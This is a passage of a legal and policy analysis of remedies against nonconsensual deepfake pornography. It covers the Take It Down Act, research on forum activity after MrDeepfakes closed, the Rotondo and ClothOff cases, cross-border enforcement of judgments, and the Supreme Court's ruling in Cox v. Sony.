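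Some victims want a court to say publicly what happened. D.L.'s lawyer said the verdict "gives D.L. back her good name", and a ruling that a video is fake could matter even more to a teacher whose school has seen it. Aikey (2026) argues in a law review post that removing images is not enough unless survivors can also sue. The victim also controls a civil case, choosing whom to sue and whether to settle, whereas the prosecutor makes the decisions in a criminal case.

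The victim controls the lawsuit, but the government cannot represent her or help her with it, according to the Justice Department's *Sharing of Intimate Images Without Consent*. She may act as her own lawyer, but that would be hard for someone who must question witnesses about a video of her own naked body. The rule that a losing defendant pays her legal fees helps only if he has the money.

A lawsuit can also spread the story. Aaron sued under her own name, and Ferrell argued that she should lose because she had posted sexual pictures of herself before. The judge rejected this, but Aaron still had to hear it argued. One of Jackson's last messages to D.L. warned that "everyone you ever meet will hear the story and go looking", and news of a trial can make that happen. Victims can ask to use a pseudonym, and the DEFIANCE Act would let judges seal filings and keep the images in the court's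 custody. With those protections, a woman who knows who posted the video and wants the files destroyed has good reason to sue him even if he has no money. If she sued a stranger who forwarded it once, she would risk the exposure and perhaps spend two years in court for a debt that he may never pay.

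## The closure of MrDeepfakes and the response of anonymous sharers

A victim who knows who posted a fake nude can decide whether suing him is worth the publicity. But most posts on the forums where people trade these images are anonymous, so the law can influence posters only if they fear being identified. In the spring of 2025, they had two new reasons to worry within a week, and researchers measured how they responded.

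The first was the Take It Down Act, which the House of Representatives passed on April 28, 2025, and President Trump signed on May 19. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or computer-made. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The act gives victims no right to sue, though a court must order a convicted publisher to repay the victim's losses.

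The Act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and, as the National Law Review explains, to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had until May 19, 2026, to comply with the removal requirements, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The second shock came on May 5, 2025, when MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, shut down with more than 650,000 users. Its closing notice said that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that lost data made it impossible to continue. The timing suggests that the provider withdrew out of fear of the bill, but nobody has confirmed this.

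### Activity on three other sites

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) covers 48 weeks of activity, from November 2024 to September 2025, on three other sites that host such images. Website A is a large forum for sexual material with a section for deepfakes. Website B lets users upload pictures under tags such as "Fakes" and "AI-generated". The third is an anonymous message board where people ask strangers to find or make explicit images. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from that board and judged that 86 percent asked for fake nudes of real people, often a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

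Activity on these sites was changing anyway, so comparing it before and after the vote would have been misleading. The researchers instead used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake category, they found the weighted mixture of other pornographic categories on the same site whose activity had most closely matched it before April 28. They then assumed that without the two shocks the deepfake category would have continued to move like the mixture. If the mixture rose by 100 posts a week and the deepfake category by 300, the estimated effect would be 200 posts a week.

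To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the exercise for each of the other categories, as if the shocks had targeted that category. Chance is a less likely explanation if the deepfake category differed more from its mixture than any other category did from its own.

| Category | What they counted | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank among categories tested |
|---|---|---|---|
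| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| Message board, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

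On all three sites, at least one deepfake category rose well above the predicted level. Website B's "Fakes" tag stayed close to its prediction and its "Celebrities" tag fell below it, but either difference could be due to chance. The gaps on Website A and the message board are large relative to the size of the categories, which averaged about 1,570 posts a week in Website A's deepfake section and about 10,340 on the message board over the whole study.

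The researchers conclude that the pressure mostly moved activity elsewhere. But posters leaving MrDeepfakes can hardly account for all of the growth on other sites. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 134 a week over the site's seven years, and Website A's increase alone was more than five times that. Either many people who had only watched on MrDeepfakes began posting elsewhere, or the other sites were growing for other reasons.

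Something similar happened in 2018, when two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks of Congress passing a law against online sex trafficking. Zeng, Danaher and Smith found that advertisements on offshore sites increased significantly within months. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after a large discussion site banned its deepfake forum.

### What else changed that spring

The vote and the closure came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects. Britain's Online Safety Act is another possible cause. Sites covered by the Act had to complete a risk assessment by March 16, 2025, and activity on Website A began to diverge from its mixture around then, six weeks before the House vote. When the researchers moved the starting date back to March 16, the weekly gap was 763 posts and 103 new contributors, almost the same as before. This makes the increase more believable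 but doesn't identify its cause.

The message board was offline from April 14 to 25 and came back three days before the vote. Its other sections went down too, so comparing against them accounts for some of the disruption, but people with a backlog of requests may have returned faster than others. With only ten sections to compare, a given section could rank first by chance one time in ten.

The result for Website B has a different weakness. The "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI tools, including pictures of people who don't exist. Use of the "Fakes" tag, for images altered to look like somebody else, did not change significantly. Users may also have switched tags. AI image tools were also improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts but not older kinds of pornography, regardless of what Congress did. The study is therefore much better evidence that the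 threat failed to reduce sharing than that it caused an increase.

The threat was also weak at the time. The study ended months before the first conviction under the Act and before platforms had to remove anything, and the researchers saw no sign of takedowns on the three sites. None of the posters faced a new risk of paying damages either.

Sweden's file-sharing law left damages unchanged but made sharers easier to identify, and internet traffic temporarily fell by 16 percent. The Take It Down Act raised the penalty but did little to make anonymous posters easier to identify, and activity did not fall. Two cases from different countries and decades can't prove that identification matters more than the penalty, but the economic model predicts this for people who expect to get away with it.

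### What forum members think and gain

Members of these forums know about the law. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied the text, but not the images, of 282,154 comments from an anonymous message board and 78,308 posts and comments from six adult AI groups on a mainstream discussion site, all from June to November 2025. Many members of the message board mentioned the Take It Down Act, and they often dismissed it. In October one asked whether anyone had been arrested, and another replied that nobody had and that people posted celebrity deepfakes every day.

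The reply was out of date, since the FBI had taken over the case of an Ohio man that summer, and he later became the first person convicted under the Act. But few people had heard of him, whereas the record companies made national news by announcing their first 261 lawsuits on a single day. The study gives examples of such conversations but no count, so it is unclear how many members shared this view. Worried members may also have left without saying so.

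More than 95 percent of the comments on the message board were anonymous. Among the few hundred people who used a name, ten wrote about two-thirds of the posts, and the most active wrote 2,769. If anonymous posting is similarly concentrated, most of the harm comes from a small group who would owe the most under per-copy damages. At $1,000 a post, the most active named poster would owe about $1.6 million for the 56 percent of his posts that shared generated images.

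To claim that sum, a victim would have to show that one person made all those posts, whereas a flat sum would require her to tie the defendant to only one. On an anonymous board, only the host's records could link the defendant to the rest, so per-copy damages make her depend more on records that may not exist.

Little money seems to change hands on the message board. Of members' 17,702 requests for somebody to create an image, only 62 received one in a direct reply. Posters seem to want an audience, and more than half of the posts that shared images got a response. A fine is hard to weigh against attention that is free and arrives within minutes.

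Money plays a larger part on the mainstream site, where 1,543 users mentioned a commercial app that undresses people in photographs. Two-thirds of them also posted a referral link, which typically earns the poster credits when somebody signs up. In October 2025 the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints from users who had lost credits. Some users moved to rival apps. This is only one app and the timing could be a coincidence, but losing credits seems to have changed more behaviour than the threat of a prison term that nobody expected to serve. Per-copy damages would not apply to most of these people, because recommending an app is not sharing a deepfake.

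### The companies behind the sites

MrDeepfakes closed because it lost a supplier, not because a victim won a judgment or a prosecutor charged its owners. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map 11 kinds of technology that the deepfake trade depends on, from AI models and app stores to payment companies. It cites an audit of 85 undressing websites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services to 62 of them and that 53 let users sign in through Google. Another investigation found 55 undressing apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Google and Apple received part of the $117 million those apps had earned.

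These suppliers have names, addresses and money, which the posters lack or hide. But Ding and her co-authors read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five expressly regulate technology companies. Most of the others punish individuals who make, request or share the images.

Pressure on suppliers can be quick. Both app stores removed dozens of the apps after press coverage, and in 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the main payment companies to stop serving sellers of deepfake pornography. It is unclear whether such pressure reduces the total. The map shows who could act, but not what would happen if they did, and the rise on the other sites after MrDeepfakes closed suggests that one withdrawal may not be enough.

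### Enforcement since May 2026

The Ohio man, James Strahler, began harassing women before the Act and continued after it took effect. He sent threats and sexual images, some real and some AI-made, to at least six women and some of their mothers. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026), and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years. He had also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The publication offence carries at most two or three years, so his sentence is a poor guide to what an ordinary poster could expect.

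In May 2026, prosecutors in New York charged two men who are more like the forum users in the studies. According to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, one allegedly posted at least 360 albums, viewed millions of times, showing about 90 women. The other allegedly posted about 113 albums of some 50 women, including private individuals. Both are presumed innocent, and each faces up to two years in prison.

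In June federal agents seized two web addresses that had offered hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice.

Peter Beck, a journalist who covers the federal courts, counted at least three people charged under the Act by July 2026. He thinks the Act has been useful against the most prolific offenders but doubts that it can prevent isolated cases, such as a boy who makes pictures of one classmate. Website A's deepfake section alone had 10,941 contributors during the 48-week study. Even if all three defendants had posted there, prosecutors would have charged about one contributor in 3,600.

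The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing the removal duty in May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. It also announced that it had written to 12 companies that offer undressing tools, warning that they seemed to have no way for victims to request removal and that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining to victims how to complain, and no lawsuit or fine under the Act had become public.

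If the agency counted each ignored request as a violation, a platform that ignored 15 could owe almost $800,000, more than the NO FAKES Act's cap for a single work. The money would go to the government, but the penalty would grow with each further ignored request, and the victim would only have to send a request and then complain. She would not have to find the person who posted the image.

### From an anonymous post to a name

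To sue an anonymous poster, the victim must first identify him, usually by filing a John Doe suit and subpoenaing the site. American courts protect anonymous speech, so judges often demand more than a complaint before they let a plaintiff unmask somebody. The best-known test comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3*, a 2001 decision by a New Jersey appeals court. Dendrite, a software company, wanted Yahoo to name a person who had criticised it on a message board. The test requires a plaintiff to try to notify the poster, including by a message on the same board, and give him time to object. The plaintiff must also identify the exact statements and produce evidence for every part of the claim. The judge then weighs the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name. Dendrite lost because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

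In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman in Delaware wanted to identify a blogger who had questioned his mental state. Delaware's Supreme Court dropped the final weighing step but kept the notice requirement. It also required enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a weak case without a trial. The plaintiff did not need evidence about matters outside his control, such as what the blogger knew or intended, which he could hardly have proved before learning who the blogger was. The councilman lost too, because no reasonable reader would have taken the remarks as statements of fact.

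A woman in a fake nude should do better than either of them. She can produce the image, show that viewers recognise her and swear that she did not consent. By the reasoning in *Cahill*, she should not have to prove yet that the poster knew this. Under the 2022 law on intimate images she can also claim the fixed sum without showing a loss, which removes the problem that defeated Dendrite. This may be the main way fixed damages help her against an anonymous poster. But a judge who doubts that the law covers deepfakes could find that she has no valid claim and refuse the subpoena. The DEFIANCE Act would settle whether deepfakes are covered.

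The tests would be a bigger obstacle for a politician trying to identify the person behind a satirical video, as they are meant to be. The subpoena that a court clerk could issue under the NO FAKES Act would bypass the tests unless somebody objected in time.

Winning permission to subpoena a host helps only if the host has records that identify the poster. A subpoena can't make a company create new records, and no general federal law requires websites to record who posted what. On the message board in the two studies, posts vanish within days, so a victim who did not save a copy may struggle to identify the post. A notice on the board may also disappear before the poster sees it. MrDeepfakes' closure notice mentioned lost data. If that included account records, the closure that victims had wanted also destroyed evidence of who had posted their images.

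When the records are missing, the lawsuit usually fails. Federal rules give a plaintiff 90 days to deliver the papers to the defendant. Judges can extend that period, but they will eventually dismiss the case if the defendant is never identified. Most federal appeals courts have also held that suing John Doe in time doesn't help a plaintiff who learns the real name only after the deadline for suing has passed.

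Investigators have more ways to identify anonymous sharers than private plaintiffs do. According to Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026), investigators identified the two men charged in New York from account records, IP addresses, social media and public information. Beck reports that the FBI matched one man's profile picture on the adult site to his driving licence records, which a private plaintiff could not have searched.

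None of these studies measured how often anonymous sharers are identified, so any figure is an assumption. If one identified sharer in ten ever pays, and a court can again reach $10,000 of his property, his expected liability is as follows.

| Sharers identified | Flat $5,000 | $200,000 for 40 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $50 | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | $5 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.50 | $1 |
| None | $0 | $0 |

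Awarding damages for all 40 copies only doubles the threat, while identifying ten times as many sharers makes it ten times larger. A man who posts on a site that keeps no records stays in the bottom row however high Congress sets the damages.

Congress could require platforms to keep posting records for, say, a year, which would probably strengthen the threat more than any increase in damages would. The rule would also expose people with good reasons to be anonymous, such as an abuse victim asking strangers for advice, to anyone who could obtain a subpoena or break into the records. It would work only on hosts that obey American law. Website A, which saw the largest rise relative to its size, offers no way to request removal, and the researchers could not establish which country's law governs it.

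## Defendants abroad: Anthony Rotondo and ClothOff

Knowing who posted a deepfake may not help the victim if the poster lives in another country. A court can order someone abroad to pay, but its officers cannot seize that person's house or wages there. Australia's internet regulator knew Anthony Rotondo's name and email address, but for almost six months it could not get him to remove any of the fake nudes he had posted of Australian women.

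### A holiday on the Gold Coast

Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 lets the eSafety Commissioner order people to take down intimate images, real or fake, that were posted without consent, and ask a court to fine those who refuse. The Act applies if either the poster or the person shown lives in Australia. It therefore covered Anthony Rotondo in principle, although he seems to have been living in the Philippines when he posted 12 fake images of six Australian residents on MrDeepfakes, a site that closed in 2025.

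According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025), the Commissioner emailed Rotondo a notice in May 2023, after he had posted the first six images. It required him to remove two of them and to stop posting pictures of the women they showed. He replied the same evening that he was not a resident of Australia, that the notice "means nothing to me", and that she should get an arrest warrant if she thought she was right. Over the next three weeks he posted six more images, some of them to retaliate against people involved in issuing the notice. She then demanded two payments of A$3,300, and he ignored those demands too.

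On October 10, 2023, Rotondo flew to Brisbane on holiday. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023) describes what followed. The federal police told the Commissioner that he had landed, and she sued him nine days later. A judge ordered him to remove the images and not to disclose the court papers, which named the people depicted. The Commissioner's staff served him by emailing the papers to several addresses linked to him. The next day he forwarded everything to 49 other addresses, some at news organisations, and attached more deepfakes.

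A second judge then issued a warrant for Rotondo's arrest for contempt of court, after considering whether he was likely to leave the country (Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 2)* (2023)). Queensland police arrested him the same day on separate criminal charges. Within about a week, while in custody, he had given the Commissioner's staff his login details so they could delete the images. The judge who fined him A$25,000 for contempt suspected he would not have been so helpful if he had still been free and in another country.

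The threat of a fine did not work on Rotondo while he was abroad, and may have provoked him. He cooperated once he was in custody, which was possible only because he took the notice so lightly that he visited Australia anyway.

### Fourteen penalties

The penalty came in September 2025. Justice Longbottom ordered him to pay A$343,500 for 14 contraventions that he had admitted.

| Contravention | Number | Penalty for each | Total |
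|---|---|---|---|
| Images posted in November and December 2022 | 5 | A$15,000 | A$75,000 |
| Image posted in March 2023 | 1 | A$18,500 | A$18,500 |
| Images posted in May 2023, after the notice | 6 | A$35,000 | A$210,000 |
| Ignoring the order to remove two images | 1 | A$20,000 | A$20,000 |
| Ignoring the order to delete his copies and report back | 1 | A$20,000 | A$20,000 |

The penalty for the March image was probably higher than for the earlier ones because the maximum per contravention had risen in January 2023 from A$111,000 to A$137,500. Both penalties were about 13 percent of the applicable maximum. For the six images he posted in defiance of the notice, the penalty was about a quarter of the maximum.

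The judge could have imposed a much larger penalty, because each day of disobeying an order is a new contravention under Australian law. Rotondo disobeyed two orders for 175 days, so the maximum for those contraventions alone was more than A$52 million, but she treated each run of days as a single course of conduct. A court-appointed lawyer urged her to treat the 12 images the same way, but she kept a separate penalty for each one because the later images were worse. She added nothing for the number of people who saw or copied each image.

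Nothing public shows whether Rotondo has paid. He told the court he had "no capacity whatsoever to pay any penalty". He offered no evidence of this, but the judge accepted that he was not well off. Any money he pays will go to the government, not to the six people in the images. In September 2026 he received a two-year sentence for 17 crimes involving deepfakes of women and girls, some of them at a Brisbane private school. He had already served the two years while awaiting trial, but Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reports that he remained in custody on other charges.

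The regulator said the penalty "sends a strong message" to anyone who does the same (eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*). Posters in Australia may well have taken it seriously, but a poster in Manila could just as easily conclude that he should avoid travelling to Australia.

### Who owns ClothOff

ClothOff is a service that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In 2023, according to New Jersey 101.5, students at a school in Union County, New Jersey, saw fake nudes on Snapchat that classmates had made with ClothOff from a photograph of a 14-year-old girl and pictures of others.

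She first sued people who had used the service. Because her claims relied partly on child pornography laws, people refused to answer questions, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that it then became extremely difficult to learn anything. Vogt had earlier represented Hulk Hogan against Gawker, a publisher with assets in the United States. In October 2025, at 17, she sued ClothOff itself in a New Jersey federal court, with help from a Yale Law School clinic.

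Her complaint names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva. It alleges that the siblings developed and run the service. A Guardian investigation had already linked them to it. ClothOff has said that nobody can use it to make sexual images of children. The girl wants the court to make the owners delete all their images and close the service.

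No published report or ruling seems to show that the plaintiff has served the defendants, that they have answered, or that the court has ordered anything. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* described even finding them as a challenge. By then, both main app stores had removed ClothOff and most social networks had banned it, but it was still available on the web and through a Telegram bot. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, which affects customers in one country at most.

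### Power over the defendant, and notice to him

An American court can rule against a foreigner only if he has enough connection with the place where it sits. The record companies litigated this question against Tofig Kurbanov, who lived in Russia and ran two websites that extracted music from YouTube videos. In 2020 a federal appeals court found that he had enough connection with Virginia, because more than half a million people there had visited his sites in a year and he had sold advertising aimed at them. The same argument should work against ClothOff if it has taken money from customers in New Jersey.

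It works less well against someone who posts a single video from abroad. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that an injury to a plaintiff in her home state does not by itself give that state's courts jurisdiction over the defendant. An ex-boyfriend overseas who sends a fake nude to her employer has plainly aimed at the place where she works, but a stranger who reshares it from Jakarta probably has not. Many of the 5,000 resharers in the earlier example might therefore be outside the jurisdiction of any American court.

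The plaintiff must then serve the defendant, which means delivering the court papers in a legally valid way. More than 80 countries, including Belarus and China, belong to the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty under which a government office in the defendant's country usually delivers the papers. This can take months. Plaintiffs would rather email the papers, but courts disagree about whether they may. In *Amazon.com Inc. v. Parkhomenko* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington found that the treaty did not prohibit emailing defendants in Ukraine and Belarus.

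In December 2025 the federal appeals court in New York ruled the opposite way on China. The owner of the children's song "Baby Shark" had emailed court papers to dozens of Chinese businesses it accused of selling counterfeits and won default judgments against most of them, according to Stanford Libraries' *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi* (2025). Two of the businesses objected in court. The judges held that the Hague Service Convention prohibits serving defendants in China by email, and that a court cannot enter a default judgment without valid service, however urgent the case, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Holds Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service on Chinese Defendants*.

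The treaty does not apply when the defendant's address is unknown. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that a plaintiff who has searched diligently without finding one can still ask the court to allow service by email. An operator who hides his address may therefore be quicker to serve than one whose address the victim knows. A federal court in New Jersey, where the New York ruling is not binding, has allowed a plaintiff to serve a foreign defendant by email and a notice on a website (Fox Rothschild). ClothOff's company may be easier to serve than the siblings, because companies in the British Virgin Islands must keep a registered agent there to receive papers.

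### Taking a judgment abroad

If the defendant has been properly served and does not answer, the plaintiff can win a default judgment within months. She then has to find where he keeps his money and persuade a court in that country to recognise the judgment as binding before she can use local procedures to seize his bank accounts or wages. The United States has no treaty with any country on enforcing ordinary court judgments, so each country applies its own rules.

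Under the traditional English rule, courts enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country when the case began or agreed to its court's authority, for instance by arguing the merits there. Lucasfilm, which makes the *Star Wars* films, won a $20 million default judgment in California against Andrew Ainsworth, who made replica stormtrooper helmets in England and sold some to Americans online. In 2009 the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce it because selling through a website did not make Ainsworth present in America.

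Courts in the British Virgin Islands start from the same English case law, so a New Jersey default judgment against ClothOff's company would probably be of little use there, where the company is registered. The company is safest ignoring the lawsuit, because defending it could make the judgment enforceable in the islands. The girl could start a new case there, at further cost, against a company that may own nothing in the islands. No treaty obliges Belarus to enforce an American judgment against the siblings.

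The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 was meant to make it easier to enforce one country's court judgments in another. It is in force among the European Union, Britain, Ukraine, Uruguay and a few others. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it. Even if every country joined, the Convention would not help most deepfake victims, because it excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, though it may still cover some disputes over licence contracts. A claim under the DEFIANCE Act looks like a privacy claim, and the NO FAKES Act would create a property right that looks like intellectual property. The Convention also excludes administrative matters, and courts traditionally refuse to collect another government's fines. Had Rotondo stayed in the Philippines, the Commissioner would have had little prospect of collecting her A$343,500 penalty there.

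### Sums that do not compensate

Even where the Convention applies, a court may refuse to enforce any part of an award that does not compensate for actual loss. Many countries already had that rule. In 1992 Germany's highest civil court considered a California judgment of $750,260 for a victim of child sexual abuse, whose abuser had moved to Germany. It enforced the $350,260 meant to cover treatment, care and suffering, but refused the $400,000 in punitive damages because German law left punishment to the criminal courts, however bad the conduct. France's highest court was less strict, accepting in 2010 that punitive damages could be enforceable if they were not out of proportion to the loss.

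This is a particular problem for damages counted per copy. Suppose the man who sent the fake video to 40 group chats moved to Munich owing $200,000, at $5,000 a copy. A German court would ask how much of that compensated the victim for her loss. At the $100 of harm per share assumed earlier, only $4,000 would. A single fixed sum has a better chance of being enforced, because the victim can present it as a fair estimate of a loss that is hard to measure, and $150,000 is at least in the range of what courts award for serious humiliation. Evidence of therapy bills and lost earnings would help her further. She doesn't need it to get statutory damages at home, but she should probably gather it if she expects to collect abroad.

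A 1980 act bars British courts from enforcing any judgment reached by doubling, tripling or otherwise multiplying a sum that compensates for loss. Fixed damages per copy are not quite the same thing, but a defendant would certainly argue that they were.

### Foreign judgments arriving in America

Victims abroad may also be unable to enforce a judgment against an American poster in the United States. Congress passed the SPEECH Act in 2010 after a Saudi businessman sued Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author, in London over a book that had sold 23 copies in England. The act forbids American courts to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as the American Constitution does, or an American court would also have found the defendant liable. Its definition of defamation includes claims that false material caused emotional distress or showed someone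 in a false light, so a suit over a deepfake could easily fall under it.

The victim of a fake nude should still be able to satisfy the second test if she has proved her case, but a default judgment may leave her without enough proof. In 2013 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Canadian award of about C$427,000 against a Mississippi blogger who had not defended himself, because the Canadian judge had accepted the plaintiffs' allegations without testing them and they could not show that a Mississippi court would have ruled for them. A woman suing an American in Sydney should therefore submit evidence that the image is fake and that he knew she had not consented, even if he never appears. If she loses in the American court, she will normally have to pay his legal fees there.

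The act will usually prevent a politician who wins damages abroad over a satirical video from collecting them, as Congress intended. It also affects the case for large per-copy damages, because if a country applied them to parody, they would be uncollectable from Americans.

### Domain names, hosts and payments

Copyright owners have been suing foreign pirate sites for years and have won very large default judgments. When nobody defends the case, judges often award the maximum damages or close to it.

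| Defendant | Award | How the court reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Sci-Hub, which offers scientific articles free (Elsevier, 2017) | $15 million | 100 works at $150,000 |
| Sci-Hub again (American Chemical Society, 2017) | $4.8 million | 32 works at $150,000 |
| Kurbanov's two music sites (2022) | $82.9 million | 1,618 recordings at $51,250 |
| Library Genesis, an online library of pirated books (2024) | $30 million | 200 works at $150,000 |

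None of these defendants is known to have paid. Kurbanov fought for years over whether he could be sued in Virginia, and stopped defending himself after he lost that point and the court demanded his server records. The people behind Library Genesis have never been publicly identified.

The court orders that came with the damages had more effect than the damages themselves. The American Chemical Society's judgment ordered companies that worked with Sci-Hub to stop. Several of the site's web addresses stopped working within weeks, and Cloudflare stopped serving it in early 2018. These orders work because foreign sites often depend on American companies. For example, a Virginia firm runs the registry of every .com address, wherever the site's owner lives. The orders made Sci-Hub harder to find for a while, but it moved to addresses run from other countries and is still online.

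A fixed sum played some part in this, since a plaintiff who does not have to prove a loss can get a default judgment quickly. The size of the sum made no difference, because Elsevier would have had the same claim on Sci-Hub's web addresses if the damages had been $750 an article.

San Francisco has tried the same approach. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 services that make fake nudes. ClothOff's company is not among the defendants he has named publicly. Most of the companies were in Estonia, with others in Serbia, Britain, Los Angeles and Santa Fe, according to heise online's *USA*. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, predicted in Fortune (2024) that if the owners ignored the suit, the city might win by default and get orders against domain registrars, hosts and payment companies "that would effectively shutter those sites".

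*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports Chiu's statement that, by February 2026, his office had served eight defendants and was still trying to serve another. Two had settled, and he expected default judgments against at least three. Eleven of the original sites had closed, "at least in California". One of the settling companies, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again (San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025)). The city traced some operators through the search and payment companies they used, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. Ten of the sites closed before any default judgment, so the investigation seems to have been enough to make some owners leave. Whether their customers went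 to other services is unknown.

Section 230 may make it harder for a private victim than for a copyright owner to force American intermediaries to act. A lawyer won a default judgment over a defamatory Yelp review, but in 2018 the California Supreme Court relied on Section 230 to rule that Yelp could not be forced to delete it. A host that refused to drop a deepfake site could raise the same defence against a privacy judgment, though many would drop the site to protect their reputation.

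Australia has since given its regulator a way to act without first finding the owner or going to court. A 2026 law lets the eSafety Commissioner issue removal and blocking notices against apps and websites used mainly to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. ClothOff could move to a new web address after each notice, but sending another notice costs far less than serving a lawsuit in Minsk.

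## Sony v. Cox and the move from users to platforms

Music companies learned how little they could collect from individuals years before deepfake victims did, and they shifted their lawsuits from users to platforms. American record companies stopped suing ordinary file sharers in 2008, after spending far more on the campaign than it brought in. By then, more people were sharing music than when the campaign began. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court described online copying as so widespread that "pursuing each individual infringer does little to stem the tide".

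Internet providers were easier to find than individual users and had money. They could also warn or disconnect a customer whom a copyright owner knew only as an IP address. The industry first tried to persuade them to cooperate voluntarily. In 2013 five large American providers began sending customers a series of warnings, as in the French scheme, but the programme ended in 2017. Cox Communications, a cable company with about six million internet customers, did not take part.

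### A billion dollars for 10,017 works

Sony and other music companies had hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects people sharing songs and traces their IP addresses. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. By Cox's account, a customer got a warning after the second notice. If the notices continued, Cox cut the connection until the customer responded, and later until the customer phoned in for a spoken warning. After 13 notices, Cox could end the customer's service.

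Cox disconnected 32 customers for infringement in the period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also had messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and showed more interest in keeping customers' payments than in acting on the notices. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified in the notices. The figure is the company's own, and some of those customers may have hidden their addresses or switched to streaming sites. If it is even roughly right, most sharers stopped when their internet provider told them to, without anybody paying damages.

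In 2019 a federal jury in Virginia found that Cox had wilfully infringed 10,017 works through its customers. It awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 a work, out of a legal maximum of $1.5 billion. *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (Stohr, 2026) gives the rate as almost $100,000 per instance of infringement, but copyright law sets these damages per work. The jury would have had the same range to choose from whether Cox's customers shared each song once or a thousand times.

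The award against Cox came to about $167 per customer. One jury had awarded comparable damages per work, $80,000 a song, against Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who could not pay. Cox could afford both to pay and to appeal.

In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the jury's finding that Cox was liable for contributing to infringement, because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing. The court rejected the jury's second finding, vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement, because Cox had not profited directly. Since the jury had set one sum for both findings, the court threw out the whole $1 billion and ordered a new assessment of damages. The Supreme Court took the case before that assessment took place.

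### What the Supreme Court decided

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. All nine justices agreed on the outcome, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them. He held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways.

A copyright owner can prove contributory infringement in two ways. One is to show that the company induced its users to infringe, as two file-sharing companies did in the *Grokster* case of 2005 by promoting their software as a tool for copying. The other is to show that the company tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Sony won on this point in 1984 because people could lawfully use its Betamax video recorder to record a programme and watch it later. Cox sold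 ordinary internet access and told its customers not to infringe. It was not liable for knowing that some of them would infringe anyway and doing too little to stop them.

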